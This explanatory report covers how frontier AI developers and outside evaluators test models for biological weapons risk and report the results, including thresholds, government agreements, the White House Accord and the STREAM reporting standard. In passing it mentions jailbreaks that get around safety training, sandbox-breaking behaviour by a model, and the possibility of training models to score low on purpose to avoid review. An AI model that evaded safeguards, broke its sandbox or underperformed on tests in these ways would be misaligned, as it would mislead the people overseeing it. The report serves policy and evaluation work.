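# Voluntary reporting and third-party evaluation of frontier AI models for biological risk

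## Why developers test their models for biological risk

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing one, the company that trained it (its developer) tests it for several severe dangers, including the danger that it could help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer runs many of the tests itself. It also gives the model to outsiders, known as evaluators or third-party assessors, who test it independently or review the developer's results. Much of this outside testing is voluntary rather than required by law. For instance, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger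 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Biological knowledge is hard to restrict because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that refused every question about toxins would be of little use to a pharmacologist. Developers therefore have to run tests to estimate how much a given model would help someone with bad intentions.

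### The novice and the expert

A threat model sets out who might do harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help. Developers work mainly with two threat models for biology.

In the novice threat model, someone with little or only basic scientific training wants to make a weapon that others have made before. The steps are known, but this person lacks the skill to carry them out. An AI model could act as a tutor, explaining each step and working out why an attempt had failed. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets the threshold for danger where such help meaningfully cuts the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker would need. The worry is largely that a good enough tutor would enable people who want to make a biological weapon but lack the skill. Few people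 can make one today, and hardly any of them want to. Specialists quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* fear that AI tools could lower the barriers for groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in 1995 by releasing sarin, a nerve gas, on Tokyo trains.

The expert threat model concerns a trained biologist or a well-funded team, perhaps inside a state weapons programme. They don't need a model to teach them biology, but they may lack a rare specialist whose judgement a new weapon would depend on. A model that could do that specialist's work could help them make a pathogen that nobody has made before. In August 2026, Anthropic argued for stricter safeguards, citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably keep offensive biological and chemical programmes. It added that sophisticated users know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

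There is some evidence that trained people do try. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Its findings covered December 2025 to August 2026, and WDBO noted that it did not name the people involved. This is the company's own account, and it concerns research that could have led to a weapon. It shows that the expert case is not just hypothetical, but not how much the model would have added to what those scientists could already do.

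### What a model cannot supply

Even with a model's help, an attacker still has to obtain dangerous materials, find a laboratory and do the work by hand. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that information alone may not be enough to overcome these obstacles. The need for hands-on skill is the least obvious of them. A written protocol leaves out much of what an experienced worker does without thinking, so a beginner can follow it exactly and still fail without knowing why. Amazon and Meta account for this in their policies by asking whether people could carry out the work reliably or consistently with the model's help, which is much harder than getting a correct answer from it.

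These obstacles probably hinder novices more than experts. A state laboratory already has the equipment, staff and materials, so what it lacks may well be knowledge or judgement, which a model can provide. A novice lacks nearly everything, and a model directly supplies only part of it. But the model might also help with some of the rest, which is why the Forum wants developers to test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work or help acquire materials and equipment.

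David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that scientists have reached no consensus on how much risk remains after all this. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told The Irish Times that the basic reason is that no one can run the whole test, because that would mean having a person build a bioweapon. In cybersecurity, a developer can let a model attack a dummy network and watch what happens. The nearest equivalent in biology is a slow and expensive laboratory experiment on a harmless substitute.

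### Safety frameworks as if-then rules

Developers have dealt with this uncertainty by writing rules in advance. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which are policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The core rule is that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place. If the safeguard isn't ready, the developer delays the model's release, or even its development, according to a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

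The primer gives an example rule for chemical and biological weapons. The rule applies once a model can give a malicious person interactive advice good enough for a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy.

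Both safeguards address known weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get around the training. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the training entirely. The second weakness makes the rule especially hard on open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights and developers can't take them back once a danger appears.

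The rule appeals partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about how near the danger is. A sceptic who thinks no model will trigger the rule for decades loses little by agreeing to it beyond the cost of the tests, because models without the capability don't need the expensive safeguards.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, in place and confirming through a further assessment that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic activated ASL-3 that month. For biology, it relies heavily on classifiers, which are separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

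In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic admitted that the capability levels it had set in advance as triggers for safeguards had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive. Anthropic therefore applies the safeguards whenever it can't tell whether a model has reached the relevant level. That seems reasonable for one company, but Anthropic concedes that its own uncertainty is a weak argument for asking the rest of the industry to act.

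### The thresholds, and which models have reached them

A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards. Developers could instead have based thresholds on the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do in biology. They could also have set a maximum probability of catastrophe, which would be a more direct measure, but nobody can estimate it reliably. The Frontier Model Forum describes capability as the compromise most developers settled on.

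The table gives OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds as the Forum recorded them in May 2025. Anthropic's thresholds come from its 2026 model reports. These public documents, which developers also call system cards, describe a model's tests and safeguards.

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats, through "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
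| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | An expert develops a "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; or the model, connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel threat by itself |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Making known chemical or biological weapons, with significant help from the model |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Developing novel weapons, with the model "functionally replacing rare expert talent" |
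| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | A substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event, through help with dual-use scientific protocols |

OpenAI's High threshold, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google DeepMind's threshold all cover the novice case. Anthropic's CB-2 and most of OpenAI's Critical threshold cover the expert case. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's decisions, also treats CB-2 as a test of whether a well-resourced team could do without extremely specialised expertise.

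These definitions all use a word such as "significant" or "meaningful" that has no agreed meaning. The point of comparison also varies. OpenAI measured the help against the tools available in 2021, while an earlier Anthropic threshold used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend. Fixing a year makes sense because if a developer compared each new model with whatever was available last month, including last month's models, every release might add only a little and no model would ever reach the threshold. But any fixed year will eventually look odd, and the Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open problem.

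Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 (all September) and Haiku 5.5 (October) as having CB-1 capabilities, and none of them as having reached CB-2, according to the model summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). In its summary for Fable 5.1, the company acknowledges that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, and it calls the classification conservative. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and act for the user, as High in biology.

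CB-2 has been harder to judge. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". Its reasons for Opus 5.5 were that experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users outside the specialty didn't notice.

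The newest model, Mythos 5.2, also stayed below CB-2. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected to how Anthropic reached it. In an exercise with expert teams, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic never stated what result would have put the model over the threshold. The objection is fair, because outsiders who can check the scores still can't check the verdict unless the developer names a figure beforehand.

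A classification alone does not determine a model's safeguards, either. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same classification, but Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader protections that also restrict some legitimate biology research. Anthropic goes further with its most capable line and releases one model in two versions, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. Organisations must apply to use Mythos, which has looser restrictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run trusted access programmes like this one, which give vetted users looser limits.

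### How voluntary testing began, and who takes part

Current testing arrangements grew out of voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged at the White House to have independent experts test their models before release, including for biological risk. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks. Around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

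Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Developers, government institutes, private evaluators and regulators want different things from the test results. A developer needs to know whether a model has reached a threshold, which safeguards that calls for, and whether it can release the model on schedule. A government institute cares more about what the model means for national security and how several companies' models compare. No single developer is well placed to make that comparison.

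Private evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio bring specialist knowledge of biology that an AI company may not have in-house. They want to know whether the developer's claims are sound, including whether the tests were hard enough and whether the testers drew out everything the model could do. Regulators are concerned more narrowly with whether the developer has met its legal duties. Companies first wrote frameworks for managing catastrophic risk voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish them.

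## How a developer submits a model voluntarily

Arrangements described as "voluntary" leave developers very different amounts of freedom. They differ in whether the developer may decline, who decides what the evaluator tests, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad. At the loosest extreme, a company could refuse any test, choose the tests itself, keep the results private and release the model regardless. Real arrangements usually remove at least one of those freedoms.

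Developers open their models to outsiders mainly by signing a public pledge, making an agreement with a government institute or hiring a private evaluator. The table shows the usual arrangement for each.

| Channel | May the developer decline? | Who sets the scope? | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Yes, by not signing. A company that signs and then backs out risks its reputation | The pledge names broad subjects, and the company picks the tests | Whoever the company chooses | The company applies its own safety framework |
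| Agreement with a government institute | Yes | The institute designs the tests within terms it has negotiated | The developer and the government, and sometimes the public | The developer decides, though the government may have other powers |
| Contract with a private evaluator | Yes, and the developer can end the work | The two sides agree it, within the access the developer allows | The developer, and others if the contract permits | The developer decides |

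Under all three, the developer decides whether to release the model, but a bad result can still hurt the developer, especially once a government knows about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing doesn't link the suspension to a voluntary test. Still, a company deciding whether to submit a model has to consider that the government has intervened before.

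Private evaluators have much less leverage over developers than government institutes do. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted the evaluators' work, but the companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A developer could also stop working with a government institute, though that would probably do it more political damage.

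### From agreement to publication

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a full account of how a submission works. Their announcements show most of the steps, and some of the rest appear in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a separate voluntary scheme in June.

A submission starts with an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the American institute in 2024, giving it access to their major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

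The announcements summarise these agreements without reproducing them, so outsiders don't know the exact confidentiality terms. The executive order gives some idea of what such terms cover, with a scheme under which the government would have to protect the developer's intellectual property, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, and accept limits on how it uses the model and what it discloses. Developers have good reason to insist on these protections, because an unreleased model is among the most valuable things they own. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract attackers. CAISI has been looking for technical ways to reduce these risks. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on methods of evaluating AI systems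 while keeping data confidential.

The developer and the evaluator then have to agree on which version of the model to test. The version that customers will use has been through safety training and may also be protected by classifiers, so it may refuse to answer questions in a biological test. The evaluator would then learn something about the safeguards but little about the model's biological knowledge. Developers therefore "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The centre has not said which developers do this or for which models. Developers also often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator may test an earlier snapshot than the one customers get.

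The length of access under the CAISSI agreements is not public. The executive order's scheme allows at most 30 days. A month is enough time to test a model on sets of questions and have specialists probe it. It is probably too short for a laboratory trial that compares novices with and without a model's help, since researchers must recruit participants, train them in basic safety and wait for biological experiments to run. A government institute that wants such evidence would have to start earlier, or run the trial on an older model and extrapolate the results to the new one.

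During testing, specialists from across the US government can join CAISI's staff and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who deal with AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which is useful in biology because a good test question may contain information that no one wants to publish. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It gave no breakdown by subject, so the figure doesn't show how much biological testing it has done.

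Some of the clearest public evidence that these institutes test models' biological capabilities is now two years old. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released. Their published reports on both models covered biological capabilities.

After testing, the evaluators give their findings to the developer, which can decide whether to fix any weaknesses. CAISI describes one purpose of its agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". Outsiders rarely learn what the evaluators recommended or what the developer changed in response.

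The developer then decides, under its own safety framework, whether to release the model. CAISI's agreements, as announced, give it no veto, and UK AISI has presented itself since its founding as a testing body, not a regulator. Publication comes last and is the least predictable step. The developer normally describes outside tests in its model report, in as much detail as it and the evaluator agree on. The institute may or may not publish its own account.

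### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Under the order, several agencies build a classified benchmark and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and codebreaking, decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether its model is likely to be covered, give the government early access to it, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive it before the public does. According to the order, these partners would mainly help secure critical infrastructure.

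In the order's text, the 30 days are the period before the developer gives a model to "other trusted partners", who would normally receive it ahead of the public. The government could therefore see a model well over 30 days before ordinary customers do. Some news reports instead describe the 30 days as the period before a model's release.

The order also forbids using this part to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery behind it, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review window. That description is fair, because a company can decline to take part, but one that does has almost no say over the test, since it can't see the benchmark.

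The order doesn't mention biology. A model becomes covered solely on the basis of its "advanced cyber capabilities", as measured by the benchmark. This may matter less for the largest general-purpose models, because a model that is very good at hacking will often be very capable in biology too, and the government would have access to it for a month. But the order doesn't direct anyone to run biological tests during that month, and the agreed limits on use might not allow them. A specialised biological AI model, trained on DNA or protein sequences and useless for hacking, would presumably never be covered.

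*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A day later, The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reported that officials were still working out with the companies which metrics to use and how to disclose results.

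In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported his remark and confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results or disclose that a review took place, so the public knows about Astra's review because Altman chose to mention it.

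Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to justify than keeping the rules secret. Developers could train a model to do well on questions they had seen, or to do badly on them if a low score spared the model a review. That argument doesn't apply to rules about who may take part and on what terms. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview they gave to big companies. Small developers can't prepare for a review if only their larger rivals have read its terms.

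In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) added that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. The Federation wants federally funded research centres to act as independent assessors and NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since then.

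### What covers biology in the United States

In practice, biological testing by the federal government depends on CAISI's agreements. They cover "national security-related capabilities and risks", which is broad enough to include biological weapons, and the 2024 tests show that the centre has interpreted its job that way. But the May announcement doesn't mention biology, and outsiders can confirm that a particular model was tested for biological risk only if the government or the company discloses it. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing or include every frontier developer.

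According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would make NSA reviews mandatory before a model is released. The reviews would examine whether the model could assist with biological weapons.

This arrangement depends heavily on a very small organisation. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI also has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

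The same Associated Press article also claims that CAISI officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office. The claim rests on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. An informal reporting line would also be hard for outsiders to detect, because its effect might be that a report is never published.

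CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It may still be testing models and giving developers detailed findings. But its reports were one of the few ways the public could learn test results without relying on the company that made the model.

Partners still publish a little of the centre's work. In late October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark and the first from its partnership with CAISSI. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best scored roughly 67%, and that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question had both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. The benchmark is welcome, but it covers chemistry,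 and the results were published by Scale rather than the government.

Congress could give the centre more stability. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a law passes, an administration can rename the centre or change its job largely as it likes, and the centre has already been renamed twice.

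### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is the most important recent public pledge, and it mentions biology. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quoted most of the text. Each company undertakes to put four "layers of controls and audits" in place:

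- **Internal controls.** The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and adds that models must not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
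- **An outside check.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord requires an outside auditor to assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but it doesn't require the auditor to test the model. A thorough auditor might do both, but one could confirm that a biological classifier runs as designed without checking whether the model can help someone grow a virus. The accord also doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, and each company picks its own.

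The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no regulatory requirement, penalties or certification process, and that no federal agency supervises compliance. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The accord may be enforceable indirectly. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. This seems plausible for a clear failure, such as never hiring an auditor. Showing that a company's biosecurity controls were not "robust" would be much harder, since the accord doesn't define the word.

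At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies committed to forming the internal teams and hiring external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

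It is less clear how much of this will concern biology. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the White House statement, says that the companies must announce a plan and timetable for critical areas, including biological security, by the end of December, and that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. But IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that drew on the news site Semafor, noted that those areas had not yet been fully defined. The companies could satisfy the accord with very different amounts of biological monitoring, at least until they agree on standards.

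### UK AISI and the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain also relies on agreements, but its institute, UK AISI, has a larger budget and a longer public record in biology. In work published by the end of 2025, it asked models to plan experiments and diagnose failed laboratory procedures, and compared their answers with those of PhD biologists. It also studied how much models help novices, and tried to get past developers' safeguards against biological misuse. It still tests models before release, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It needs developers' consent to do this, and a company that stopped cooperating could release its model untested without breaking British law.

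The British government is also setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which has a similar name to the institute but a different role. The Lab will use AI against biological threats, focusing at first on detecting outbreaks sooner and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the announcement as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, largely as computing, credits for using their models and technical support.

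Both companies will also give the Lab trusted access to their models, and Google DeepMind will seek to do the same. The Lab has government backing, but its scientists will use the models as research tools. The announcement gives them no part in deciding whether a model is dangerous or in checking a developer's safeguards, so this access is not a submission for evaluation. They may well notice a worrying capability during their research, but a developer that wants the British government to look for such capabilities before release still has to go to UK AISI.

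## What the developer reports, and to whom

When a developer releases a frontier model, it normally publishes a model report that covers the biological tests it ran. Some developers publish other documents too. For example, Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 has a section on how people might use the company's models to produce known chemical or biological weapons, what the models could do at the time, and which safeguards the company had in place. Government institutes and private evaluators may see much more, but usually on confidential terms.

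Public reports are useful because most people who could spot a flaw in a test of biological risk work for neither the developer nor its evaluators. A university virologist might notice that the questions were too easy, or that the developer had compared the model with the wrong kind of expert, but only if the developer had described the test. Mistakes are fairly likely, since companies often run and interpret these tests under heavy pressure to launch.

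A report can also do harm. An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause damage. For example, a developer might reveal which step of making a pathogen its model explains best, or which of its models is easiest to get dangerous answers from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also covers attention hazards, where a report alerts people to a possible misuse they might not have thought of.

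### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues, who came from organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research group GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can give to any model. It was not designed for uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without a model's help, though many of the same points apply.

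Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the rest. McCaslin and colleagues don't think outsiders have enough information to scrutinise the tests unless a report fully satisfies every criterion.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could describe a badly designed test in full, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still get top marks, because readers would have what they needed to find the mistake. A secretive developer might run excellent tests and score close to zero. Readers should therefore not use the scores to decide which model is safer, and STREAM explicitly warns against it.

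The information also has to be in the report itself, because a reader who has to assemble the evidence from several documents can easily miss something. A developer gets no credit if it puts its threat model in a separate risk report, or if it leaves readers to look up the human scores in the paper that introduced a benchmark.

### What readers lose when a detail is missing

**Threat relevance** covers how a test relates to a weapon. The developer has to name the kind of attacker it has in mind, the route to harm and the capability that would help the attacker. It also has to give an example question and answer, with dangerous parts redacted if necessary. Without these, a reader can't judge whether a score is relevant to weapons. For example, a model might answer every textbook virology question correctly but be unable to help someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

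The developer must also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, since real laboratory work is harder than the test. A model that scores above 60% might have the skill, but it needs further testing. Readers who see only the score can't tell that the test can help rule out expert skill but can't show that a model is dangerous.

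Nine of the 28 criteria concern test construction and grading. They cover the number of questions, the format of the answers, the scoring method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. If people graded the answers, the developer should report their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If another AI model graded them, the developer should name it, describe its instructions, and report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. Researchers have found that automated graders can favour answers from models in their own family.

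When these details are missing, readers can't separate the model's ability from the quality of the marking. A rigid answer key may reject a correct answer because the model used different units, which makes the model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. A lenient key has the opposite effect.

**Elicitation** means the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out a model's full capability. Under STREAM, a developer states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and how hard the testers tried to get around them. It also describes the elicitation, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on computing. Readers need these details because a model could score low if it doesn't know the answer, if it refuses to give it, or if the testers gave up too early. After a successful jailbreak, the model would still fail only if it didn't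 know the answer.

The developer needs to report which version of the model was tested because it may sell the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. A biological score for "the model" would then be ambiguous. Testing with and without safeguards helps, but the version without them doesn't always score higher. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training that removes refusals may also damage the model's abilities.

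To meet the criteria on **model performance**, a developer reports the average score and often the best one, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results under other test conditions. The best score can matter more than the average in biology, because an attacker may need only one good answer. Uncertainty matters because many of these tests are short. If a model gets about 60% on a test of 60 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 12 percentage points either way, treating the questions as a random sample of those the testers could have asked. With 300 questions, it extends 5 to 6 points either way. A reader who doesn't know this might take a 5-point rise on the shorter test for progress when it could easily be chance.

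Test conditions can make an even bigger difference. In another made-up example from the same paper, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions but reaches 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing power and the best of five attempts. A developer could truthfully publish either figure without the other.

A score also needs a **baseline**, usually the performance of human experts on the same test. The developer should report how many people took part, what they specialised in, how it recruited them, how long they had and what tools they could use. Otherwise "better than experts" could mean better than a few badly paid biologists working outside their field without internet access, which would exaggerate the danger. If a human comparison is impossible or uninformative, the developer should explain why and offer a different baseline. Comparing a model only with its predecessors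 is risky, because each model may be only slightly better than the last while the improvements add up to a dangerous capability.

The last five criteria cover **interpretation**, and a developer can meet them once for the whole report. The developer should state its conclusion, how each test contributed to it, and what results would have changed it. It should predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if it will release the weights. It should disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

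Without this group, a reader can check every number and still not know why the developer reached its decision. The criterion on disagreements is probably the hardest to enforce, because outsiders can't tell when the company has left out a dissent.

### How three reports compared in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to suit the standard.

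For most benchmarks, two authors graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one author did the initial grading of the Gemini report, for lack of time. The authors sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. This was a sensible check, because all three had helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying.

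They counted 23 criteria rather than 28. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so a benchmark doesn't normally have to meet all of them. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the remaining seven, even partly.

These figures make the reports look better than they were, because a criterion counted as met if any developer had met it for any one benchmark. For individual benchmarks, the reports met a much smaller share of the criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of fixing errors in laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

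Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill, because each developer left out information that another reported. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions by SecureBio about laboratory problems. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but left out the human experts' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores without confidence intervals.

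Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. They acknowledged that the virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

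The seven criteria that no developer met included three important ones: printing an example question, describing elicitation in full and specifying concretely what would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether answering them required simple facts or a plan, which would pose very different risks. Publishing one of the 33 would do little damage to the test, though developers are right to worry that published questions will end up in training data.

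These were also some of the better reports of their time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven developers had published on chemical and biological testing. It rated Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and found nothing published for DeepSeek R1. The comparison by Reed and colleagues therefore shows good practice in spring 2025, not the practice of the whole industry, and all three models are now old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed.

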